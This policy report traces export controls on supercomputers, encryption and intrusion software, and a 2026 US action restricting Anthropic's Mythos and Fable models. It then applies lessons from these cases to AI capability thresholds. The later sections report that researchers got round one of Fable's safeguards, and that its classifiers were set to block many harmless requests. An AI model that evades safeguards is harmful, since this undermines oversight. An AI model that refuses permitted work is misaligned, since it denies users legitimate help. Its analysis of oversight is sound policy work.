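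| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Reason or background |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | New agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Another agreement with Japan; Washington had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | *Building on the Basics* |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Machines thought to be widely available |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Faster mass-market chips expected within months |
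| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-chip computers expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Growing availability, partly through linked computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-chip computers expected in early 2002 |

On average, the limit doubled about every 13 months. By 1998, a personal computer with one of Intel's Pentium II chips scored about 408 MTOPS, more than twice the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer.

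### The method of upper and lower bounds

Goodman and colleagues did their study at Stanford for the Commerce and Defense Departments, which wanted a better basis for the limit than bargaining between agencies and industry. They argued that export controls on computers rest on three premises: that some important military problems need very fast computers, that some hostile countries are capable of working on those problems, and that officials can in practice keep the computers from those countries. There is no reason for a control unless the first two are true, and it doesn't work unless the third is.

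The premises imply a lower and an upper bound for any sensible limit. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that officials can't stop the countries they worry about from buying or building. The upper bound is the lowest speed above the lower bound that an important military use requires. A limit below the lower bound burdens sellers without stopping anyone, and a limit above the upper bound allows sales of computers fast enough for dangerous uses.

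To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues looked at a computer's size, price and age, how many had been sold, whether dealers handled the sales, and how easily a customer could upgrade it. Silicon Graphics, for example, sold a two-processor machine for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. Customers could add processors themselves, so the maker couldn't be sure how powerful a machine had become. The study assumed that such models could no longer be controlled about two years after they first shipped, once a second-hand market had developed.

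For the upper bound, they asked engineers to name the least powerful computer that would do each job. Many design and testing jobs needed less than 1,000 MTOPS and were already beyond control. The computing needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode was also beyond control. But one group of military uses, including submarine-detecting sensors and some radar processing, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

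| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Next group of military uses begins at | Room for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 2,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 2,200 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 2,400 |
| By 2000 | over 16,000 | above both groups | depends on new uses |

A limit of 4,500 would have worked in 1995 but been out of date a year later. A limit of 9,000 would have been enforceable, but it would have lifted controls on the machines needed for the first group of uses. A limit just under 7,000 would have lifted controls on very few machines that could still be controlled, and it would have lasted until 1997. After that, officials would lose control of the machines for most of the first group wherever they set the limit. According to the study, some models might become uncontrollable after one year instead of two, which would bring the jump to 7,600 forward to 1996.

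Because the figures went out of date so quickly, Goodman and colleagues wanted them reviewed at least once a year. The government adopted their figure of 7,000 for civilian buyers in January 1996, then left it unchanged for three and a half years. For military buyers it chose 2,000, less than half the lower bound. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, asked why. It reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that officials could neither explain the figure nor produce any record of how they had reached it.

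### What pushed the limit up

The main cause was the ordinary microprocessor. By 1995 a single-processor workstation could match a single-processor Cray Y-MP from the late 1980s, and makers had begun putting many processors into one cabinet. These multiprocessor workstations became about a hundred times faster in three years. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to lift the controls because the company's workstations exceeded their limit.

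The government increasingly based the limit on forecasts of what shops would soon sell. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Officials expected eight-chip computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000.

Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit, and called the whole system of controls ineffective. But clusters do best on work that splits into independent pieces. In a weather forecast, each region affects its neighbours, so the processors must constantly exchange data over a slow network. Goodman and colleagues had left clusters out of their lower bound for this reason.

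GAO used clusters on both sides of the argument. In 2000 it criticised the president's reports for failing to admit that clusters had overtaken the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) stressed how hard clusters were to run and objected that a higher limit would spare hostile countries the trouble of running them. The Commerce Department replied by quoting the 2000 report. Both points can be true, since a control can fail to stop a country and still make its work slower and more expensive. But anyone who wants to keep a control for that reason has to show that the delay is worth the lost sales.

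### Whether foreigners could supply the machines

In 1998 GAO found little sign that buyers could get comparable computers from other countries, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the American controls ineffective. American law calls this test foreign availability, and it addresses the argument exporters often make that a control is useless because buyers will go elsewhere. The Japanese and European makers faced similar controls at home, and China, India and Russia made only small numbers of weaker machines. In a companion report, also called *Export Controls*, GAO noted that American makers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier 3.

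The Commerce Department called foreign availability a "Cold War concept". It preferred to ask whether a computer was available worldwide, including from American companies and their dealers. That test better reflects how computers get past export controls, but it makes the argument for raising the limit partly circular. Each increase puts more American computers on the world market, and officials can then cite them as a reason for the next increase. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency similarly told GAO that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

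Controls can also create foreign suppliers. In 1986 India's weather bureau received a Cray under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian institutes, frustrated by these conditions and by the price, built their own machines from commercial chips. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 machines from one product line, including some in Germany, Canada and Russia.

### Industry and Congress

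The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an alliance of American computer companies in August 2001. The companies told officials that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would capture it unless the limit was raised. The president's report to Congress named ten companies that would make such machines. When GAO contacted them that spring, only Unisys was making them. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

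Few sales depended on the change. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 and approved all but one. The department denied that the letter was the only reason for the change, pointing out that most of the 33 countries that coordinated controls on such goods wanted to drop computers from the list.

Congress tried to slow the increases in the limit. After the 1996 change, Commerce's licence approvals fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports of fast computers rose from about 300 to more than 3,300. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million. A law of November 1997 required sellers to give the government ten days' notice before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3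 country, and required Commerce to inspect each one after delivery. The president had to justify any higher limit to Congress. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) also mentions a compulsory waiting period, which kept the August 2000 changes from taking full effect for some months.

These rules caused delay, but the government still raised the performance threshold for controls five times in two and a half years. Inspections fell far behind, with more than 700 still to do in China by January 2002. An inspector could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but could rarely tell what it was calculating.

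### The missing security analysis

GAO repeatedly complained that nobody had worked out what hostile countries would do with the faster machines. The Stanford study was supposed to assess this but didn't, because its principal author found that the government wasn't collecting the necessary data. The Defense Department did no threat assessment before the 1996 change either because, according to a former official, nobody had asked it to. GAO also thought the lower bound rested on weak evidence. The study said, for instance, that a computer model becomes hard to track once between 200 and several thousand units have been sold, but it never estimated what better tracking would cost.

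It was possible to assess how much fast computers would help, at least for nuclear weapons programmes, but the Energy Department's study came in June 1998, two and a half years after the export limit had changed. The study found that fast computers would help China's programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just tested weapons, and data from those tests would let them make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers.

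The 1997 law required the president to report on whether other countries could supply the machines, all the military uses the new limit would allow, and how those uses would affect national security. His August 2000 report mentioned 22 military uses, but GAO counted 172 in a follow-up to the Stanford study, 47 of them on computers between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one of 28,000. Some of those jobs might have run on slower machines, since the list recorded what people had used, not the minimum they needed. In 2002 GAO reported that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs.

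The government answered that exports of fast computers could no longer be controlled anyway. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, attributed this to rapid technical progress in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998). Commerce also argued that many military jobs could run on slower machines and that computers alone would not improve a country's weapons industry. In 2002 the State Department accepted some of GAO's criticism of the procedure but not its conclusion.

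GAO asked about the upper bound, but the government's reply was about the lower one. If hostile countries could get the machines, analyzing their military uses would not have made them controllable. The Defense Department could still have used the analysis to decide what to prepare for, which is why GAO recommended in 2000 that it work out what countermeasures it needed. The government's reply was also weaker in 2002 than it had been before, because the government had raised the limit for machines that almost nobody was selling yet.

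### Replacing an outdated measure

MTOPS itself was becoming a less accurate measure of performance. It depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and ignored how quickly the chip could fetch data from memory. In December 1997 a group of experts found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Three years later officials and industry agreed that the measure was no longer valid. Replacing it was slow, partly because Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 law and partly because every alternative favoured some makers' designs over others.

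The replacement came in April 2006, after the countries that coordinated their controls had agreed on it. "Adjusted peak performance" counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that scientific simulations mostly use, and weights them by type of processor:

*APP* = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + …

Here *R* is a processor's top speed in trillions of calculations per second. *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors have the higher weight because they usually came closer to their top speed on difficult scientific problems. The new limit was a score of 0.75. A computer with 500 ordinary processors, each doing 5 billion calculations per second, has a top speed of 2.5 trillion and scores exactly 0.75. A vector machine reaches the limit at a top speed of about 0.83 trillion.

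The new measure also changed how strict the control was. The 32-chip Itanium computer that had justified the 2002 limit would have scored less than 0.04, so the limit for machines of that type rose roughly twentyfold. The new formula also covered only processors that share memory, which left out personal computers joined by an ordinary network. It measured a single machine better, but it did little about the problem that had led GAO to call the controls ineffective.

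### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI thresholds become outdated in much the same way, as Anthropic's entry-level test did. Setting a fixed date to review each threshold, as Goodman and colleagues proposed for computers, would make it harder for a company to revise a threshold only when it is about to cross it. Reviewers would also have to apply the old and new measures to the same models, because switching to a better measure can hide that the limit has become much looser, as happened in 2006.

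Commercial pressure affects AI thresholds too. In 2001 the computer makers supplied the forecast that justified a higher limit, and AI developers now run most of the tests that determine whether they have crossed their own thresholds. The foreign availability argument reappears in OpenAI's adjustment clause, and the ten companies named in the president's report show why OpenAI should have to confirm what a rival has done before relaxing its own safeguards.

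The method of bounds works fairly well for biology and cybersecurity. The lower bound is the help that anyone can already get from a downloadable model, since a developer gains little by making its own model refuse to give it. The upper bound is the least help that would make an attack much more likely. Once the lower bound passes the upper, society has to rely on other defences, such as vaccines and patched software.

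But officials could count computers and calculate their speed from a data sheet. A model's abilities become known only through testing, and a thief can copy its weights, which nobody could do with a Cray. Officials can still count AI chips, so the controls on selling them to China resemble the old computer controls much more than a capability threshold does.

The biggest difference from automated AI R&D is where the danger lies. The United States feared what other countries would do with fast computers, so it could restrict them abroad while promoting them at home, where its own weapons laboratories bought the fastest machines available. The danger from automated AI R&D begins at home, and a company can hold back regardless of what its rivals can do. Known military uses of computers also didn't require more computing power over time. A problem that needed 7,000 MTOPS in 1995 needed no more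 in 2000, and often less, so officials who raised the limit could in principle list the military uses they would no longer be restricting. A company that lets its models automate research can't make such a list, because the research may produce abilities that nobody anticipated.

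## What happened when encryption and hacking tools were under export control?

The public's safety depends on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and on researchers who use hacking tools to find flaws before criminals do. It did not depend on fast computers, although export controls on those machines cost American makers some sales. The United States relaxed its encryption controls in stages between 1996 and 2000. It later helped rewrite an international control on hacking tools that it had agreed to but never put into effect.

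### How the encryption controls worked

Until 1983, American companies needed a State Department licence for every encryption export, because encryption was on the munitions list alongside weapons. The department could take as long as it liked and refuse on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision.

The government's main concern was intelligence gathering. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), argued that encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. Officials knew encryption would spread eventually, but according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, they wanted to delay the spread and learn in detail what companies were selling.

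Delay was a realistic aim because most people use whatever protection comes with their software. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, so weak encryption in their products probably left a lot of foreign traffic readable. Few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary office software, and the council found that several foreign security products allowed dangerously short passwords. But American rules could not affect the major powers, which made their own codes, and anyone with some technical skill could download an encryption program.

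Americans got the weak encryption too. No law limited what companies could sell at home, but supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold the exportable one everywhere. Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser on disk and a weak one for download, and far more Americans used the download. The controls weakened the protection people got by default, which helped the intelligence agencies and harmed the public.

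### Key length as a threshold

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. Someone who doesn't have the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

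In the summer of 1995, a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January, an MIT student also did this in eight days, using a single $83,000 computer.

In principle, officials could have looked for a key length that would stop criminals but not the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Suppose the NSA could test keys a million times as fast as a criminal gang. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 20 extra bits multiply it by about a million. If the gang could break keys of up to 40 bits, the NSA could break 60-bit keys in the same time, and a limit of 50 or 55 bits would seem to stop the gang but not the NSA.

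But the NSA would want to read many messages, and reading a thousand in the time the gang needs for one uses up ten of the 20 bits. Companies also need some secrets to last. If computers double in speed every year and a half, as the council assumed, keeping a secret for 15 years takes ten extra bits, which uses up the rest of the gap. The NSA's 20-bit advantage is invented for this example, but the conflict was real. The more messages the agency wanted to read, and the longer companies needed their secrets to last, the harder it was to find a key length that suited both.

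The National Research Council recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export and raising the limit regularly. In return, companies would give the government confidential technical details of their products. The government had published a 56-bit encryption method, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and a DES key would take 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. The council thought DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade.

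Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a DES message in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, roughly 100,000 times as many as the student's computer, for about three times the price. The council had allowed for faster computers, but it had expected a purpose-built machine to be far more expensive. Officials also had no obvious next limit to set, because longer keys add almost no work for users, and at 128 bits even the NSA has no hope of trying every key.

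### The attempt to keep a spare key

The government's alternative was to allow strong encryption if someone kept a spare key that officials could obtain with legal authority. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every key. Few people bought it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

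Later versions, known as key recovery, let private companies hold the keys. In November 1996 President Clinton moved all encryption not designed for military use from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) acknowledged people's growing need for encryption to protect their privacy and the market's importance to the economy. But the move changed less than exporters had hoped. Commerce normally had to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) removed that requirement for encryption. Clinton also gave the Justice Department a vote on licences.

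Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a company could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop or market key recovery. It had to renew the permission every six months by showing that it had met agreed milestones. This was a kind of if-then commitment, since companies could export the products only while they worked on the safeguard.

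Few customers wanted the safeguard. Those abroad had little reason to buy a product that might let American officials read their messages. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that the plan would set up worldwide government surveillance without protecting privacy. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security experts warned that a store of spare keys would be a target for thieves, and that nobody knew how to run one securely on the scale required. Users would have paid for the system and taken on the extra risk, while police and intelligence agencies got most of the benefit.

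### Electronic commerce and the rule of January 2000

Banks had long been able to buy American encryption of any strength for money transactions, because officials thought the financial system was worth protecting. Once people began shopping online, that reasoning applied to far more than banks. The council had pointed out in 1996 that shops, manufacturers and their customers would soon be sending financial data across borders too. The government extended the exception one group at a time, until it was simpler to list who could not buy strong encryption than who could.

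| Date | What companies could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Approved algorithms |
| January 1997 | 56-bit products | Progress on key recovery |
| September 1998 | Any key length to banks in listed countries | Technical review |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products to most buyers; any length to online merchants in listed countries | Technical review; no key recovery |
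| January 2000 | Any key length to non-government buyers; retail products to anyone | Technical review; embargoed countries excluded |

Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a company could usually ship a product 30 days after submitting it for review. Exports to foreign governments still needed a licence unless they were retail products, and exporters had to report some sales. Programmers could post open source code online if they told the bureau where it was. The government gave up most of its effort to delay strong encryption but still pursued its other aim of learning what companies sold.

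The broken codes were stronger evidence against the controls than industry's figures for lost sales, because anyone could see that the permitted products no longer protected their users. The sales figures probably did not decide the policy. Trade groups' estimates ranged from $160 million in known losses in 1993 to as much as $60 billion in sales of related computer systems at risk in 2000. The council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it considered even the lowest plausible figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, significant. The controls also faced opposition in Congress, where by 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen them.

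### Source code as speech

The government was also losing in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle. Its source code, the text that programmers write and read, filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it abroad. The later Commerce rules let him export the code in a printed book but not on a disk. Officials argued that they were controlling what the code could do, not the ideas in it.

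In May 1999 two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence restrained speech in advance. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no appeal to a court. The judges did not decide whether the same protection covers object code, the form a computer runs.

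The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case, then sent the case back to the district court after the government changed the rules. In 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a district judge decided that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules. The case probably put pressure on the government, but it left no binding Ninth Circuit decision that encryption controls were unconstitutional. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in April 2000 that source code counts as speech, but it did not decide whether the controls were lawful.

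### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The next dispute was over export controls meant to protect people from government spyware. European companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. In December 2013, the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate controls on dual-use exports, agreed to restrict exports of the tools used to create and operate such spyware.

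The export controls defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They covered the systems used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with this software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. This was meant to cover companies that sell spyware systems without treating everyone with an infected phone as an exporter.

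The definition caused trouble because it described a method that defenders also use. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's browser. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short program that gets past the browser's protections and makes it run her instructions. That program is intrusion software, and an explanation of how to write it could be controlled. She might then need a licence to tell the company how to reproduce the attack, while its customers remained exposed. But the controls did not apply to published information, so she could avoid the licence by publishing the details, where criminals could read them before the company had fixed the flaw.

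In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. The department would have refused licences by default for tools that used previously unknown flaws. It received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its security staff worked in many countries and constantly exchanged details of flaws. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how the rules applied in Japan. Researchers at the contest demonstrated attacks on phones so that the makers could fix the flaws.

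These objections were effective partly because they were about specific tasks that the rule would interrupt. Encryption companies had spent years arguing over hypothetical sales, whereas security researchers could point to a bug report and ask whether it needed a licence. Officials had not meant to control bug reports, so they could concede the point without giving up their aim. Commerce dropped the draft, and in 2016 the United States asked the other countries to change the agreement itself.

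In December 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement's members exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the control on operating intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded ordinary software updates authorised by the device's owner. The definition of intrusion software stayed the same, but bug reports no longer needed a licence, because the exemption was based on what the information was used for.

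The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. Exporters can send the listed tools to most countries without a licence, but they generally need one for government users in countries that raise security concerns and for many private users in China and Russia. Private users in those two countries can still take part in disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. An exporter loses the exemption if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to break into a system without the owner's permission.

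This arrangement keeps most defensive work legal, but exporters have to find out who their customers are and what they intend. That is difficult when the customer is a government, which may buy a tool for police work and also use it against political opponents. In November 2021 Commerce took a more direct approach by putting NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on a list of companies that cannot receive American goods and technology without a licence. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although it follows much of the group's list. It had licensed NSO's sales to foreign governments, so a licence requirement protects dissidents only if the officials who grant the licences want to protect them.

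### What harm followed?

Police wiretap records are one of the few public measures of how much stronger encryption has hindered the government. The federal courts began collecting figures on encryption in wiretaps after the 2000 rule. They recorded no case in which encryption defeated investigators until 2012, when there were four, and the number has grown since. These figures leave out wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption to defeat them. They also cover only criminal investigations inside the United States, while the export controls were mainly about foreign intelligence, where the losses are secret.

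The agencies found other ways to get around encryption. Documents leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that worked partly by secretly influencing the design of commercial products. Even someone with all the secret records would struggle to say how much access the agencies lost because of the 2000 rule itself, since strong encryption was already spreading through foreign products and free software. Government assessments made while the controls were in force help little. The Department of Commerce found that the controls achieved their purpose of "denying the export of commercial encryption items" whose export would harm national interests, but a refused export doesn't show that the buyer went without encryption.

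Some of the harm from the controls themselves is easier to document. In the 1990s, the rules required companies to use short keys in encryption products for export. In 2015, 15 years after that requirement ended, researchers found that roughly a third of encrypted websites still accepted those keys. An attacker could trick some modern browsers into using a short key, then break it with about $100 of rented computing.

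Nobody can count the attacks that a broader control on intrusion software would have prevented. NSO and its customers did not depend on the exemptions for researchers, so governments' continued purchases of spyware after 2017 don't show that the exemptions were to blame. Governments also did not always apply the existing control strictly. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence to export its spyware in 2015 and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked files had exposed the company's customers. In 2023, by contrast, German prosecutors used the same control to charge four former managers of FinFisher, a spyware company that had grown out of Gamma Group, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence.

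## What happened when the United States put commercial AI models under export control?

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration extended export controls to AI models. Its rule covered a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run a copy. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. That many operations would take 10,000 chips about 116 days if each chip did a thousand trillion a second.

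The rule dealt with foreign availability better than the old limits on fast computers had. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model weaker than the best open one, however much computation had been used to train it. Officials would not have had to keep raising the limit, because each stronger open model would have exempted the closed models weaker than it. American companies and those from certain allied countries could send controlled weights almost anywhere without a licence, though they had to store them securely. But the limit was based on training computation, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the limit.

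Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the result a rescission, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, officials who wanted to restrict a model a year later had no working rule for AI models and had to use other powers.

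### The release of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic was the first to restrict Mythos. In April 2026 it shared the model with a limited group of companies and institutions and, Fortune (2026) reported, warned that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for a wider release. Members of the group, called Project Glasswing, used the model to fix flaws in their own systems, so they valued it for the same skill that made it dangerous. In early June, Anthropic opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

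On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 went to the public. Fable 5's classifiers passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, and Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

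Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round one of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the weakness could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the workaround had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same flaws.

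### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Such letters impose a licence requirement on one named company without a general rule. The Commerce Department had regularly used them to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. This one covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The term meant anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as foreign companies and other bodies. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main passage, which required a licence for each export of either model "until further notice".

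Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He did not mention the weakness in Fable's safeguards or explain how the models would help a foreign army. Anthropic, Sacks and the press connected the controls to Amazon's finding. There may have been another reason. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to parters too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would help explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had never depended on Fable's safeguards.

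Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality. If it had 200 million foreign users, a quick check that correctly identified 99.9% of them would still have let 200,000 through. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and that evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whose access the letter did not restrict.

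### How the government lifted the controls

The government lifted the controls in two steps, after almost daily talks with the company.

| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreign persons | Licence needed for all foreign persons |
| 26 June | No licence needed for approved organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
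| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could choose who received it. The government approved more than 100 American companies and agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July but was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones.

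Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the government's own testers considered even the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the weakness justified a worldwide ban.

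The 30 June letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. He gave no criteria for that decision and no way to appeal it.

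### What counts as an export?

Export law mostly concerns things that pass from one country or person to another. Fable's users sent it questions and received answers but never received its weights. To require a licence for ordinary use, the government had to treat access to the model as an export of the model.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers also discuss "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home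 country.

There are two main arguments that access to a model is an export. The first is that someone with access can take much of what makes the model valuable through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The second is that some answers might count as technology, which the export rules define as information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and Rozenshtein thinks that definition arguably covers some of what the models produce.

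Most of the legal analyses find these arguments strained. The Commerce Department's export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that merely having potential access to technology doesn't count as a release. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The argument about the models' answers doesn't fit the letter very well, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item they would help to make.

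Congress also seems to have assumed that existing law didn't cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department the power to control it, but the bill was still pending in June. Even if remote access counts as an export, the military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, so it is a weak basis for a worldwide ban.

The government's case for the ban is strongest for employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But that part of the ban could also have done the most to delay fixing the weakness. Rozenshtein warned that it might keep out some of the researchers needed for the fix, and that a lasting ban would make it hard for American companies to hire foreign talent.

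Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which relieved the company's immediate problem but did not settle what the law allows. The department could therefore claim the same powers again.

### Who reviewed the decision?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. Applications for export licences normally go to the State, Defense and Energy Departments, but S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said is-informed letters don't need those departments' formal approval. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call, and that CAISI was responsible for such evaluations.

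His answer may not cover both of the powers that Lutnick used. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, had asked whether the department followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before officials identify an emerging technology to control. It also asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had a chance to see the evidence and fix the problem first. An interagency review would have taken time, but another agency might have asked how a company could exclude foreigners within 90 minutes before the department sent its letter.

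### Costs and gains

People defending computer systems, including those in the United States, lost one of their best tools. Within two days of the order, more than 80 security executives and experts had signed a public letter asking Lutnick to withdraw it, and Bloomberg Government later put the number at more than 100. The signers argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. The order did not cover other companies' models, so attackers already using those were unaffected.

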